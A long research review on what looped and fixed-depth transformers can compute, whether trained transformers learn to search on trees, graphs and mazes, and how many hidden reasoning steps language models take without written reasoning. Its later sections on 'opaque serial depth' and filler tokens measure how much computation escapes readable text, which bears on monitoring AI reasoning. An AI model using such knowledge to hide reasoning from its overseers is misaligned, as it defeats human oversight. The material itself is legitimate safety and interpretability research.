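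| Number of loops | Constant precision | Growing precision |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC⁰ | TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *N* | AC¹ | TC¹ |
| Proportional to (log *N*)² | AC² | TC² |

Circuits in AC¹ and TC¹ use the same gates as those in AC⁰ and TC⁰, but their depth may grow in proportion to log *N*. In AC² and TC² it may grow in proportion to (log *N*)², and the pattern continues for higher powers. For an input of 1,024 tokens, log₂ *N* is 10, its square is 100 and its cube is 1,000. A number of loops that grows in proportion to a fixed power of log *N* is called polylogarithmic. Together, these classes form NC, which contains the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

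One half of the proof is simple. If a constant-depth circuit can replace one pass through the block, a stack of such circuits can replace many passes, and the stack's depth grows with the number of loops. For the other half, Svete and colleagues showed that a looped transformer can take a description of a circuit as input and evaluate it level by level, using a constant number of loops per level plus some for preparation.

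A transformer that repeats a block a fixed number of times, whether eight or a thousand, is still in TC⁰. Looping leads to a larger class only if the number of loops grows with the input. If it grows logarithmically, the transformer can also solve graph connectivity, even with one-way links and constant precision.

Svete and colleagues found that transformers with equally many separate layers reach the same classes, as long as a simple procedure can generate the weights for each input length, so this gain doesn't require weight sharing either. Of the four things that recurrence can supply, serial steps therefore account for the larger classes. Reusing weights keeps the model small and lets one set of weights handle inputs of every length.

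Adding width is far less effective than adding depth. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width or padding grows polynomially. Written reasoning can help, but only if it is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer also stays in TC⁰ if it writes a number of tokens proportional to log *n*, whereas that many loops are enough for connectivity. Many very short chains of thought cannot replace one long one either. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Let Me Think!* (2025) that, if TC⁰ does not contain L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does little better than chance on a version of connectivity.

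Some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, probably have no shortcut like doubling. The circuit's depth may be nearly as large as its size, and each level can depend on the previous one in any way, so there is no obvious method for combining two stretches of the computation before their inputs are known. The problem is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in P. Unless NC equals P, a polylogarithmic number of loops is too few to solve it.

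### Do these limits rule out search?

The theory does not support the conclusion that a fixed-depth transformer cannot search because it can take only a few serial steps and search takes many.

The limits concern inputs of unbounded size. If the conjecture is true, every fixed-depth transformer fails on some sufficiently large maze, but the limits don't establish how large. A standard Sokoban level has 64 squares inside its outer wall. For a route across a board of this size, even Merrill and Sabharwal's wasteful construction needs only 30 layers.

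The same limits apply to a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of iterations, because it takes the same number of serial steps before it moves, whatever the size of the board. DRC(3,3) applies nine layers before its first move, and Guez and colleagues' ten thinking steps add 90 more. But someone can give it more thinking steps for a harder level without training a new network.

Under the theory, a network must also answer every input correctly to count as solving a problem. A network can solve 95% of ordinary levels with rules that fail on rare or difficult ones, so a proof that no transformer solves all cases would not rule this out.

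However, the basic doubling method determines whether two squares are connected without producing a route, so a positive result on connectivity is not yet evidence of search. To recover a route of 64 steps, the network would also have to store a midpoint for each pair of squares. It could then look up the square halfway along the route, then the squares halfway along each half, and so on. If it also stored distances and kept only the shorter of two competing stretches, it would be generating partial plans, comparing them and selecting one. This would meet the definition of search, although it would be very different from the process in the Sokoban agents.

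This difference could affect how researchers look for plans. Bush and colleagues probe for directions of movement at each square. During doubling, the activations would instead encode which distant pairs of squares are connected. A probe for directions might detect little until the last few layers, even if the network had been computing the route from the start.

### The complexity of Sokoban

Finding a route across the board is one part of solving a Sokoban level. Solving the whole level is also a connectivity problem, but each vertex is a complete arrangement of the player and the boxes.

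On 64 open squares there are 635,376 ways to place four boxes, and the player can stand on any of the other 60 squares, which gives about 38 million arrangements. If the path length covered doubles each round, 26 rounds are enough for a path of any possible length between two arrangements. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, the construction then needs 18 + 2 × 26 = 70 layers, and some existing language models have more. But it would also need over 10²² padding tokens and a table listing every possible move. The number of serial steps is therefore not the main obstacle. A practical solver needs good rules about which pushes are worth considering, so that it can ignore nearly all of the arrangements.

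If Sokoban keeps four boxes as the board grows, the number of arrangements grows only polynomially, roughly as the fifth power of the number of squares. This version is in NL, like connectivity with one-way links. The general game is harder because the number of boxes can grow with the board, which makes the number of arrangements grow exponentially.

General Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Theorists have proved that PSPACE is larger than L, which contains TC⁰, so no fixed-depth transformer can solve Sokoban levels of every size, and this limit doesn't depend on a conjecture. PSPACE is also provably larger than NC, so a polylogarithmic number of loops isn't enough either.

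A recurrent network can run for much longer than a fixed-depth transformer, but it probably can't solve general Sokoban either. Even if its running time grows polynomially with the board, it can solve only problems in P. General Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and nearly all theorists believe that P is smaller than PSPACE. The difficulty of general Sokoban is therefore no reason to expect that a recurrent network can search and a transformer cannot. Both have to rely on methods that work for the kinds of level they are given.

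### From possible weights to learned weights

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them. For instance, the 17 preparatory layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's design depend on weights chosen to compute quotients and remainders, and there is no particular reason to expect training to yield those weights.

On simpler tasks, however, transformers do learn methods whose depth grows about as slowly as the theory predicts. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers to follow references through strings of 100 letters. Each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops the models could follow, up to 16 hops with six layers. The attention patterns resembled the intermediate steps of the doubling construction.

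Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track five objects while a sequence of instructions rearranged them. They measured how long a sequence each model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. According to a formula fitted to the results, about five more layers doubled this length, close to the four layers per doubling that their construction for such tasks requires. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it follow only about seven more instructions.

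Both tasks gave the models a correct answer at every position in the sequence, so training could reward a method that worked only over short distances and then extend it. Neither task required choosing between alternatives, since each letter or instruction determined the next step.

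## Do fixed-depth transformers trained on search problems learn to search?

Small transformers can learn to find routes of many steps in a single forward pass, but only if researchers choose the training problems carefully. The methods they learn build many stretches of a route at once and join them, much as the Sokoban agent does. These methods may not count as search, because they mostly determine which points connect and do not compare routes.

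The models in this section are trained from random weights and answer without writing out any reasoning. Most output the next step of a route, while others follow a chain of facts or determine which points are connected. The models are much smaller than the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, and their tasks have simple, known solutions, so researchers can examine more closely how they work.

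### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to find paths in trees with 16 vertices. A tree is a graph whose branches spread from one vertex, the root, and never rejoin. The model received a list of links, a goal at the end of one branch, and the root, then wrote the path from the root to the goal one vertex at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

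The difficult decisions come at forks far from the goal, and the model makes them by working backwards from the goal. Every vertex except the root has exactly one vertex directly above it, so only one path leads up from the goal.

1. The first layer copies the upper vertex of each link into the position of the lower one, so that one position stores the whole link. It also copies the goal into the last position, where the model makes its prediction.
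2. In each later layer, attention finds the link whose lower vertex is the one reached so far, and copies its upper vertex into the last position. This extends the path by one step.

Six layers can climb at most five steps in this way. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped activations between trees. If the fourth layer supplies the vertex three steps above the goal, its output from another tree with the same vertex in that position should work just as well. With such swaps, the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

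For longer paths, the model also uses positions that it doesn't need for anything else, such as those of commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. While the last position climbs from the goal, the register tokens climb from other vertices. Suppose a six-step path runs from A through B, C, D, E and F to the goal G. By the fourth layer, the last position has climbed from G to D. In the same three layers, a register token that started at D has climbed to A. A later layer can join the two stretches at D, and the model can then write B.

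A probe could read these extra stretches from the register tokens with an F1 score of 92.8%. When the researchers replaced the register tokens' activations with those from another tree, the model's predictions did not change if the goal was up to four steps away, barely changed at five steps, and changed a lot beyond that.

The last two layers also favour any vertex below the current one that has further links. This heuristic rules out dead ends, which is often enough to choose the right next step on long paths, because they have few side branches in such small trees. The model therefore combines an exact method with informed guesses for cases the method can't solve.

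Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled lists of links but analyzed it mainly on lists ordered from the ends of the branches to the root. Order can matter because a token in such a model cannot attend to later tokens. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer solved every three-step problem, 46.1% of four-step problems and 25.1% of five-step problems. The paper's theory predicts that three layers can solve a four-step problem only when the facts come in a suitable order, for example with the third fact after the second and fourth.

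### Sets of reachable points

In a general graph, several links can lead into the same vertex, so working backwards involves choices too. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used graphs with one-way links and no loops. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next vertex on a path between them.

They measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps the model has to look beyond the start. If the goal is six steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, two steps are enough to rule out the wrong branches, and the lookahead is two. Randomly drawn graphs of up to 41 vertices almost never have a lookahead above six, so a model trained on them sees few hard cases. Saparov and colleagues therefore constructed "balanced" training graphs:

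1. They drew a path of a chosen length from the start to the goal, and added wrong branches that were equally long or one step longer.
2. They added a chain of links leading into the start, so that the start wasn't always the one vertex without incoming links.
3. They added more vertices with random links, so that the number of links at a vertex didn't give away the answer.
4. They shuffled the vertex numbers and used every lookahead equally often.

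They also tried star graphs, in which several chains of equal length lead away from the start and one of them ends at the goal. All the models had six layers, with one attention head per layer, and were trained on 883 million examples. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model answered correctly.

| Training graphs | Random graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
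|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Star, chains of varying length | 65 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

The model trained on random graphs does very well on other random graphs but fails once the lookahead reaches five. The model trained on balanced graphs works almost everywhere. A score of 49% at a lookahead of 20 is no better than guessing, because a graph with 41 vertices has room for only two branches of that length.

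Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights in the successful models one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. They then changed parts of the input to see what information those weights depended on. They concluded that the model stores, at each vertex's position, a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, attention copies in the set stored at a vertex on the edge of the current set, and the model merges the two sets. The distance covered can double with each layer, as in the constructions from complexity theory, but here the model learned the method during training.

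For the model trained on all balanced graphs, the researchers could trace an unbroken series of such merges from every vertex on the correct path to the final answer in 92% to 99% of test problems. For an untrained network, they could do this in at most 5%. They acknowledge that the trained model may use other methods at the same time.

The model also merges less efficiently than it could. Only 69% to 86% of its merges joined the largest sets available at that layer. Six layers are more than enough for 20 steps, so training never rewarded the most efficient merges. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 fails on much longer ones. The Sokoban agent's signals fade on large boards for a similar reason.

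### Larger graphs and larger models

The method could in principle handle much larger graphs, but models trained on larger graphs learned it less often. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. The share of models that learned the task fell to almost zero as the maximum rose towards 50 vertices.

On graphs of up to 31 vertices, models with 0.9 million to 60 million weights showed no clear relation between size and the amount of training needed to solve the task. Versions closer to ordinary language models, and versions that received the links as sentences, had the same difficulty with larger graphs.

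Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not give future transformers a robust ability to search. That conclusion goes well beyond their experiments, in which the largest model had 60 million weights. The amount of training also mattered. The successful models in the table handled graphs of up to 41 vertices after training on 883 million examples, while the models in the test of graph size trained on 236 million. The results do establish that a transformer can have enough layers to solve a search problem and still not learn to solve it.

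### When a shortcut wins

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied why transformers sometimes learn a shortcut. Their models receive a table of a graph's two-way links and predict whether a path connects each pair of vertices. A two-layer transformer trained on random 20-vertex graphs got every pair right on almost all new random graphs. It did so on almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, or of two separate groups in which each vertex is linked to all the others in its group.

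The model had learned to count links. In a random graph, two vertices with many links usually belong to the same large cluster, so predicting that they are connected is mostly correct. But if the graph consists of two separate, densely linked groups, every vertex has many links, and the model wrongly predicts that vertices in different groups are connected.

Ye and colleagues explain this with an exact limit on how many steps a given number of layers can cover. Suppose each position already stores all vertices within *r* steps. Attention can match two positions whose sets overlap, which may be up to 2*r* steps apart, and copy one set into the other, which adds another *r* steps. The reach therefore triples with each layer, so *L* layers cover 3^*L* steps, or nine for two layers and 27 for three. They proved that a simplified transformer can reach this limit and, if none of its weights are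 negative, can't exceed it. In experiments without that restriction, accuracy dropped beyond the predicted distance, including in an ordinary two-layer transformer.

Training on graphs with longer paths strengthens the shortcut. If two connected vertices are 12 steps apart, a two-layer model can't find the connection by merging sets, but counting links may still give the right answer. Unconnected pairs weaken the shortcut, because it wrongly predicts connections between them. The method the model learns depends on which kind of example has more influence. When Ye and colleagues removed all graphs with distances above nine from the training data, the same two-layer transformer learned a method that also worked on the separate chains and groups.

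Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer model has a capacity of three steps, but after training only on graphs with distances of up to two, it failed on longer chains. This may explain why adding layers to the original model didn't fix its failures. Three layers cover 27 steps, which is longer than any path among 20 vertices, so excessive distances can't have caused the deeper models' failures. But the distances in their training graphs were also far below their capacity.

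The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues shows that a network can learn both an exact method and a shortcut. Some of its training paths were too long to climb directly, and the shortcut is most useful on those paths.

### How many steps training discovers

Saparov and colleagues trained their successful models on a mixture of short and long lookaheads. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested training without the short ones. They used star graphs with two to ten branches and trained each model on a single branch length. The model has to name the first vertex on the branch that leads to the goal, and the training signal comes only from that answer. A method that covers only three of four steps scores no better than guessing, so training doesn't reward partial progress.

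An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million weights learned to perfectly solve problems with up to five branches of three steps each. When the branches had four steps, it did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of branches. Models with 16 or 32 layers failed at the same point, as did wider models and models with more attention heads.

Training went through two stages. The model first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which is right half the time when there are two branches. In the runs that succeeded, accuracy later jumped to nearly 100%. In the four-step runs, the model began to memorize its training graphs instead, and its accuracy on new graphs stayed at the level of guessing. With ten branches, it didn't even complete the first stage.

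The small transformer failed at four steps when trained on final answers alone, but its eight layers can compute longer searches. Xu and colleagues also trained it to write out the steps, then gradually removed the written steps from its training. It ended up solving six-step graphs with two branches in a single forward pass.

Xu and colleagues argue that training on a mixture of depths makes the difference, because a model can learn a two-step method, be rewarded for it, and then extend it. Saparov and colleagues' star-trained model supports this: it also trained only on star graphs, but with chains of varying length, and it handled lookaheads of up to 20. But the experiments differed in other ways too. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million fresh examples and let every position attend to every other. Xu and colleagues repeated 100,000 examples up to 500 times, which makes memorizing easier,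 and their model could attend only backwards. Nobody has yet run an experiment that changes only the mixture of depths.

The tree model was also trained on a mixture of depths, because it learned to write complete paths, and the last choices on every path are only a step or two from the goal.

### Transformers that solve mazes

A project studying how maze-solving transformers carry out search-like reasoning has found how they store a maze, but not how they choose a route through it.

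Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, gave their models a maze as a list of connections between neighbouring squares, followed by a start and a target. The models then wrote the path square by square. The best model wrote exactly the right path for 82.4% of new 6 by 6 mazes without loops. It ended at the target in 99.2% of them, but sometimes passed through walls to get there. The first step after the start was correct in 86.7% of cases, compared with 98.0% for a randomly chosen point on the path. This gap is consistent with looking far ahead being the difficult part.

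Probes could reconstruct the layout of the whole maze from the activations at a single token, most accurately after the second layer. In a smaller model, one attention head attended mostly to squares one step away from the current one. These findings were correlational, so the stored layout might have had no influence on the path the model produced.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) showed that a transformer's internal representation of a maze does influence the path it writes. They trained two six-layer models, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, first-layer attention heads copy information about the two squares of each connection to the semicolon that follows it in the list. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features with only a few active at once, they found features that represent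 single connections. When they switched on the feature for a connection that didn't exist, the model could write a path through the wall. Switching off a feature to close an open connection worked less often.

The models therefore hold a map of the maze and use it. Neither paper identifies the procedure that turns the map into a route. The mazes in the 2024 experiments had no loops, so each had only one route. A model could have solved all of them without comparing routes, for example by filling in dead ends.

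### Compared with the Sokoban agent

Like the Sokoban agent, the tree and graph models build many pieces of a route in parallel and join those that meet, rather than extending a single route from the current position and turning back when it fails.

| | Sokoban agent, DRC(3,3) | Tree model | Graph model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the pieces start | Boxes and targets | The goal and several other vertices | Every vertex |
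| Growth in one layer | One square | One step, until the last layers join pieces | Up to twice the previous reach |
| Layers | Three, used again at every tick | Six, each used once | Six, each used once |
| Effect of extra time | The plan can improve | None | None |

The tree model doesn't share weights between layers, so five layers each had to learn the same operation, climbing one step, and there is no further layer to continue the climb. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, learned one set of plan extension kernels and applies it at every tick. Like the ResNets trained on Sokoban, the transformers gain nothing from receiving the same problem again.

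The Sokoban agent can also undo part of a plan, by erasing a dead end or suppressing one of two competing routes. The mechanisms described in the transformers only add to earlier results. They have nothing to undo when climbing a tree from the goal, because each node has only one parent and so there is only one route to follow. When they build a set of reachable vertices, the ones already found remain reachable as more are added.

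Some of these differences may come from the tasks rather than the architecture. The transformers learned from correct answers to problems that stay fixed, while the Sokoban agent learned from rewards in a game where its pushes change the board and can make a level unsolvable.

### Does expanding every reachable point count as search?

A method counts as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates them and selects one. The graph model is a borderline case, as a small example shows. Suppose the start leads to A and C. A leads to B and then to the goal G, while C leads to D and then to E. After merging, A's set contains B and G, and C's set contains D and E. The model should answer A because A's set contains the goal.

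One can describe this as search, because the model computes the set reachable from each of two options and selects the option whose set contains the goal. Breadth-first search also expands everything within reach. Saparov and colleagues also use the word for their model.

This description has two problems. A set, unlike a plan, has no order. A's set would be the same if A had direct links to both B and G, so the model can't use it to determine what to do after reaching A. At most, the model compares plans that are one move long.

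It is also uncertain whether the model evaluates the wrong option. Saparov and colleagues point out that the merging could run backwards, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it. G's set would then contain B, A and the start, and the model would only have to pick out the start's neighbour in that set, which would not include C. Their analysis traced merges along the correct path, so it cannot show whether the model rejects C or never considers it. An intervention might show this. If researchers added G to C's set and the model then answered C, that would be good evidence that it chooses between options based on where they lead.

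The tree model is nearly the opposite. It has a plan, because its last position holds an ordered series of vertices and the swapping experiments confirm that the model acts on that series. But on short paths it has nothing to select, since there is only one way up from the goal. On longer paths, it builds stretches of path from several vertices and uses those that overlap with the path up from the goal. This is closer to generating and selecting partial plans, although the only criterion is whether a stretch connects.

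There is no evidence in either model that two routes to the same goal compete, as they do in the Sokoban agent. The training tasks did little to encourage such competition, because each tree has just one path to the goal, and Saparov and colleagues accepted any path, however long. A task that rewarded only the shortest of several routes would better test whether a fixed-depth transformer learns to compare them.

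The tree model has an explicit goal, which researchers have not found in the Sokoban agent. The first layer copies the goal into the position where the climb begins. However, this goal comes from the prompt, and Hubinger and colleagues were worried about objectives that emerge from training.

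## How many hidden steps can a language model take, and what does writing add?

The small transformers trained on search problems mostly had to answer immediately, but a language model can write out its reasoning first. Within one forward pass, a fixed-depth model can take at most as many hidden serial steps as it has layers, however long its text is. Without written reasoning, the best models of late 2025 could chain two or three remembered facts with moderate accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can chain about four or five. Writing lifts the limit on serial steps because each written token re-enters the model at the first layer.

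### Four layers and three tokens

In each layer, attention uses the layer below's output at the current token and at earlier ones. A result can therefore move up one layer at a time and reach later tokens on the way, but it cannot move back down.

In a four-layer model with a three-token prompt, layer 4 at any of the three tokens can use what layer 3 computes at token 1, but layers 1 to 3 at token 2 cannot. The chain ends there because no layer comes after layer 4. Even with a thousand-token prompt, layer 4's output at the last token would depend on a chain of only four layers.

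The count changes if the prompt is only token 1 and the model writes tokens 2 and 3 itself. Layer 4 at token 1 determines token 2, which then enters the model at layer 1. The table gives the longest chain of layers leading to each result, including the layer that produces it.

| | Any token, if all three are in the prompt | Token 1, in the prompt | Token 2, written by the model | Token 3, written by the model |
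|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Layer 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The last result now depends on 12 layers in sequence. But no more than four of them in a row are hidden, because the chain has to pass through a written token after every fourth layer.

A token also carries very little information. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses as one example a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and activations of 2,048 numbers per token. Choosing one token conveys about 17 bits, while the activations take up 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number. Anything the top layer computed beyond those 17 bits does not reach the first layer.

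### Opaque serial depth

Layers are a rough unit because one layer contains many operations that depend on each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a finer measure. A model's "opaque serial depth" is the length of its longest chain of simple operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. Each operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers has a depth of three, as the eight become four sums, then two, then one. Every token an ordinary language model writes counts as readable, so the longest chain lies within a single forward pass.

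For the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, the calculated upper bound on depth is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. The bound is 11,522 for a text of 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for one of 131,072. It grows with length because attention has more numbers to add up, but a text 128 times longer raises it by only about 1%.

A general formula for ordinary transformers comes from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. With *L* layers, activations of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly

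*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17).

For example, a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 64 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,504. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only 256. Sheffield and colleagues found that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years.

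These figures measure what an architecture allows, and it takes experiments to find out how much of its depth a trained model uses on a given question.

### Chaining remembered facts

A common test uses questions with two "hops" that the model must answer immediately, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

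A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts in hidden steps, because it may have seen both facts together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, tested models on questions that combine real facts rarely found together, such as a composer's age at death and the order in which US states joined the union. He chose question types with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. The table shows two models' results with and without filler, which here means the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the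 question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The older GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near the level of guessing. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. The Gemini results are slightly less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each Gemini answer himself and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but he could not fully rule out reasoning that the service didn't report.

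Another of his comparisons shows how much accuracy falls when a question requires one more serial step. He asked models for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death. In a harder version, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of the sums but only 7.3% of the harder questions, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can recall the two facts in parallel, but it can look up the element only after adding them. The harder questions didn't use atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two sets don't match perfectly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

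Recalling an element's name is not difficult in itself. The problem may be where a model stores its facts. If they are in the weights of particular layers, the model can recall a second fact that depends on the first only when a layer that stores the second comes after the layer that recalled the first. A recurrent network doesn't have this problem, because it reuses the same weights at each step.

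One of Greenblatt's results fits this explanation. He gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed, so it could look up each one by matching text in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Its layers were evidently enough for that many lookups when it did not have to recall the facts from its weights.

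### Four or five hops in GPT-6 Astra

Rohan Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new questions for *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* and asked Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each one at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Four of the questions differ in how they identify a city but end in the same way. The city's airport is named after an inventor, and each question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

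| How the question identifies the city | Lookups needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The study is small and informal, and a model may have memorized some combinations, which would let it skip a lookup. But the questions were written for the test, so data contamination is unlikely to explain the results.

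Astra may not be an ordinary fixed-depth transformer, because part of it is reportedly a looped transformer (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*). *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suggests that looping could help beyond adding depth, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. No published experiment separates this effect from Astra's other improvements.

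### Path-finding and planning

Unlike a chain of remembered facts, which has only one possible continuation at each step, finding a path involves alternatives. Xu and colleagues' small transformers learned to look three steps ahead on star-shaped graphs, but not four. The team also gave similar tasks to large models. After training on final answers alone, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few solved examples in its prompt.

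The number of layers does not explain these limits. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, enough to extend a path far beyond five steps even if each layer added only one step, and further still if each layer doubled the path's length. Methods that models learned on paths of up to five steps also worked on paths of up to eight, so finding a method in training was evidently harder than running it. The small models could likewise carry out longer searches than they could discover in training.

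Models also plan in ordinary writing. To end a sentence with "accountant", for example, a writer has to put "an" before it rather than "a". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked for such planning in the Qwen-3 models. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to write that word or concept. It calls this "forward planning", and uses "backward planning" for cases where the intended word also affects the words that lead up to it. Both became stronger in larger models, but forward planning did so at smaller sizes. When the models wrote rhyming verse, they kept track of the rhyme and the end of the line, but even the large ones did not plan backward. A plan for one word is much smaller than the Sokoban agent's 50-move route.

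The broadest comparison is in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which tested Astra on 37 benchmarks without chain of thought. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and its score was 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
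| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra improved much less on Sudoku and KenKen than on chess. People often solve these number puzzles through long chains of deduction or by trying a number and taking it back, and both are hard to fit into a few serial steps. Familiar patterns may be more useful in chess puzzles.

The same study also estimated Astra's "time horizon", the time that people need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's was three minutes. The plain calculation for Astra gave 2.5 hours, but the benchmarks had too few long tasks for a reliable result. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with long tasks, and assuming Astra would score zero on them, reduced it to about 19 minutes. The study's best estimate is 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would really score zero on such tasks, and would say only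 that the horizon is probably above eight minutes.

Neither figure is a count of hidden steps, because a transformer can do many of the additions in a long sum in parallel, while a person does them one at a time.

### Why filler and repetition help

Filler improved the results on multi-hop questions, even though counting from 1 to 300 gives the model no information relevant to them. Filler adds tokens but no layers, so the model can do more work in parallel, but the longest possible chain of hidden steps stays the same length.

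A comment on a Redwood Research blog post explains how filler tokens placed after a question can help a model answer it. Each filler token can attend to the question, so its activations can hold part of the computation, and the final position then collects the results through attention. Filler placed before the question would not help, because a token cannot attend to later ones.

To add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death, the model could recall 92 at one filler token and 76 at another, leaving only the addition for the final position. Repeating the question has the further advantage that the activations at every word of the second copy can use the whole question, whereas those in the first copy can't use later words.

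Greenblatt measured both effects in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT)…* (2025). He used 3,000 generated arithmetic problems, each with five to seven operations, and 907 fairly easy competition problems. Every prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to give only the number. Opus 4.5's accuracy changed as follows when an arithmetic problem was repeated more times in the prompt.

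| Copies of the problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.2% | 55.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 60.4% | 59.8% | 59.9% |

Most of the gain came from the second and third copies, and copies after the tenth added nothing. We would expect this pattern if extra width helps until something else, such as depth, becomes the limit. On the competition problems, five copies raised accuracy from 45% to 51%. Counting to 300 or adding 300 words of meaningless Latin had the same effect, so the content of the filler seems to matter little.

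Not every model benefits from filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common tests. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to improve in Greenblatt's experiments. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% when the problem was repeated but fell to 31.8% with filler. Astra scored 77.1% on competition mathematics without filler and gained 12.4 percentage points with 500 filler numbers.

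It is less obvious why filler should help with a three-hop question, where each fact depends on the last. The model may have enough layers for the chain but often fail at one lookup, in which case more positions would give it more attempts. It could also save a step by working ahead. Some positions could recall Tesla's age while others recall the elements with numbers 84 to 88, and the final position would then only have to pick the match. This would use more positions in place of more layers, but nobody has shown that models do it.

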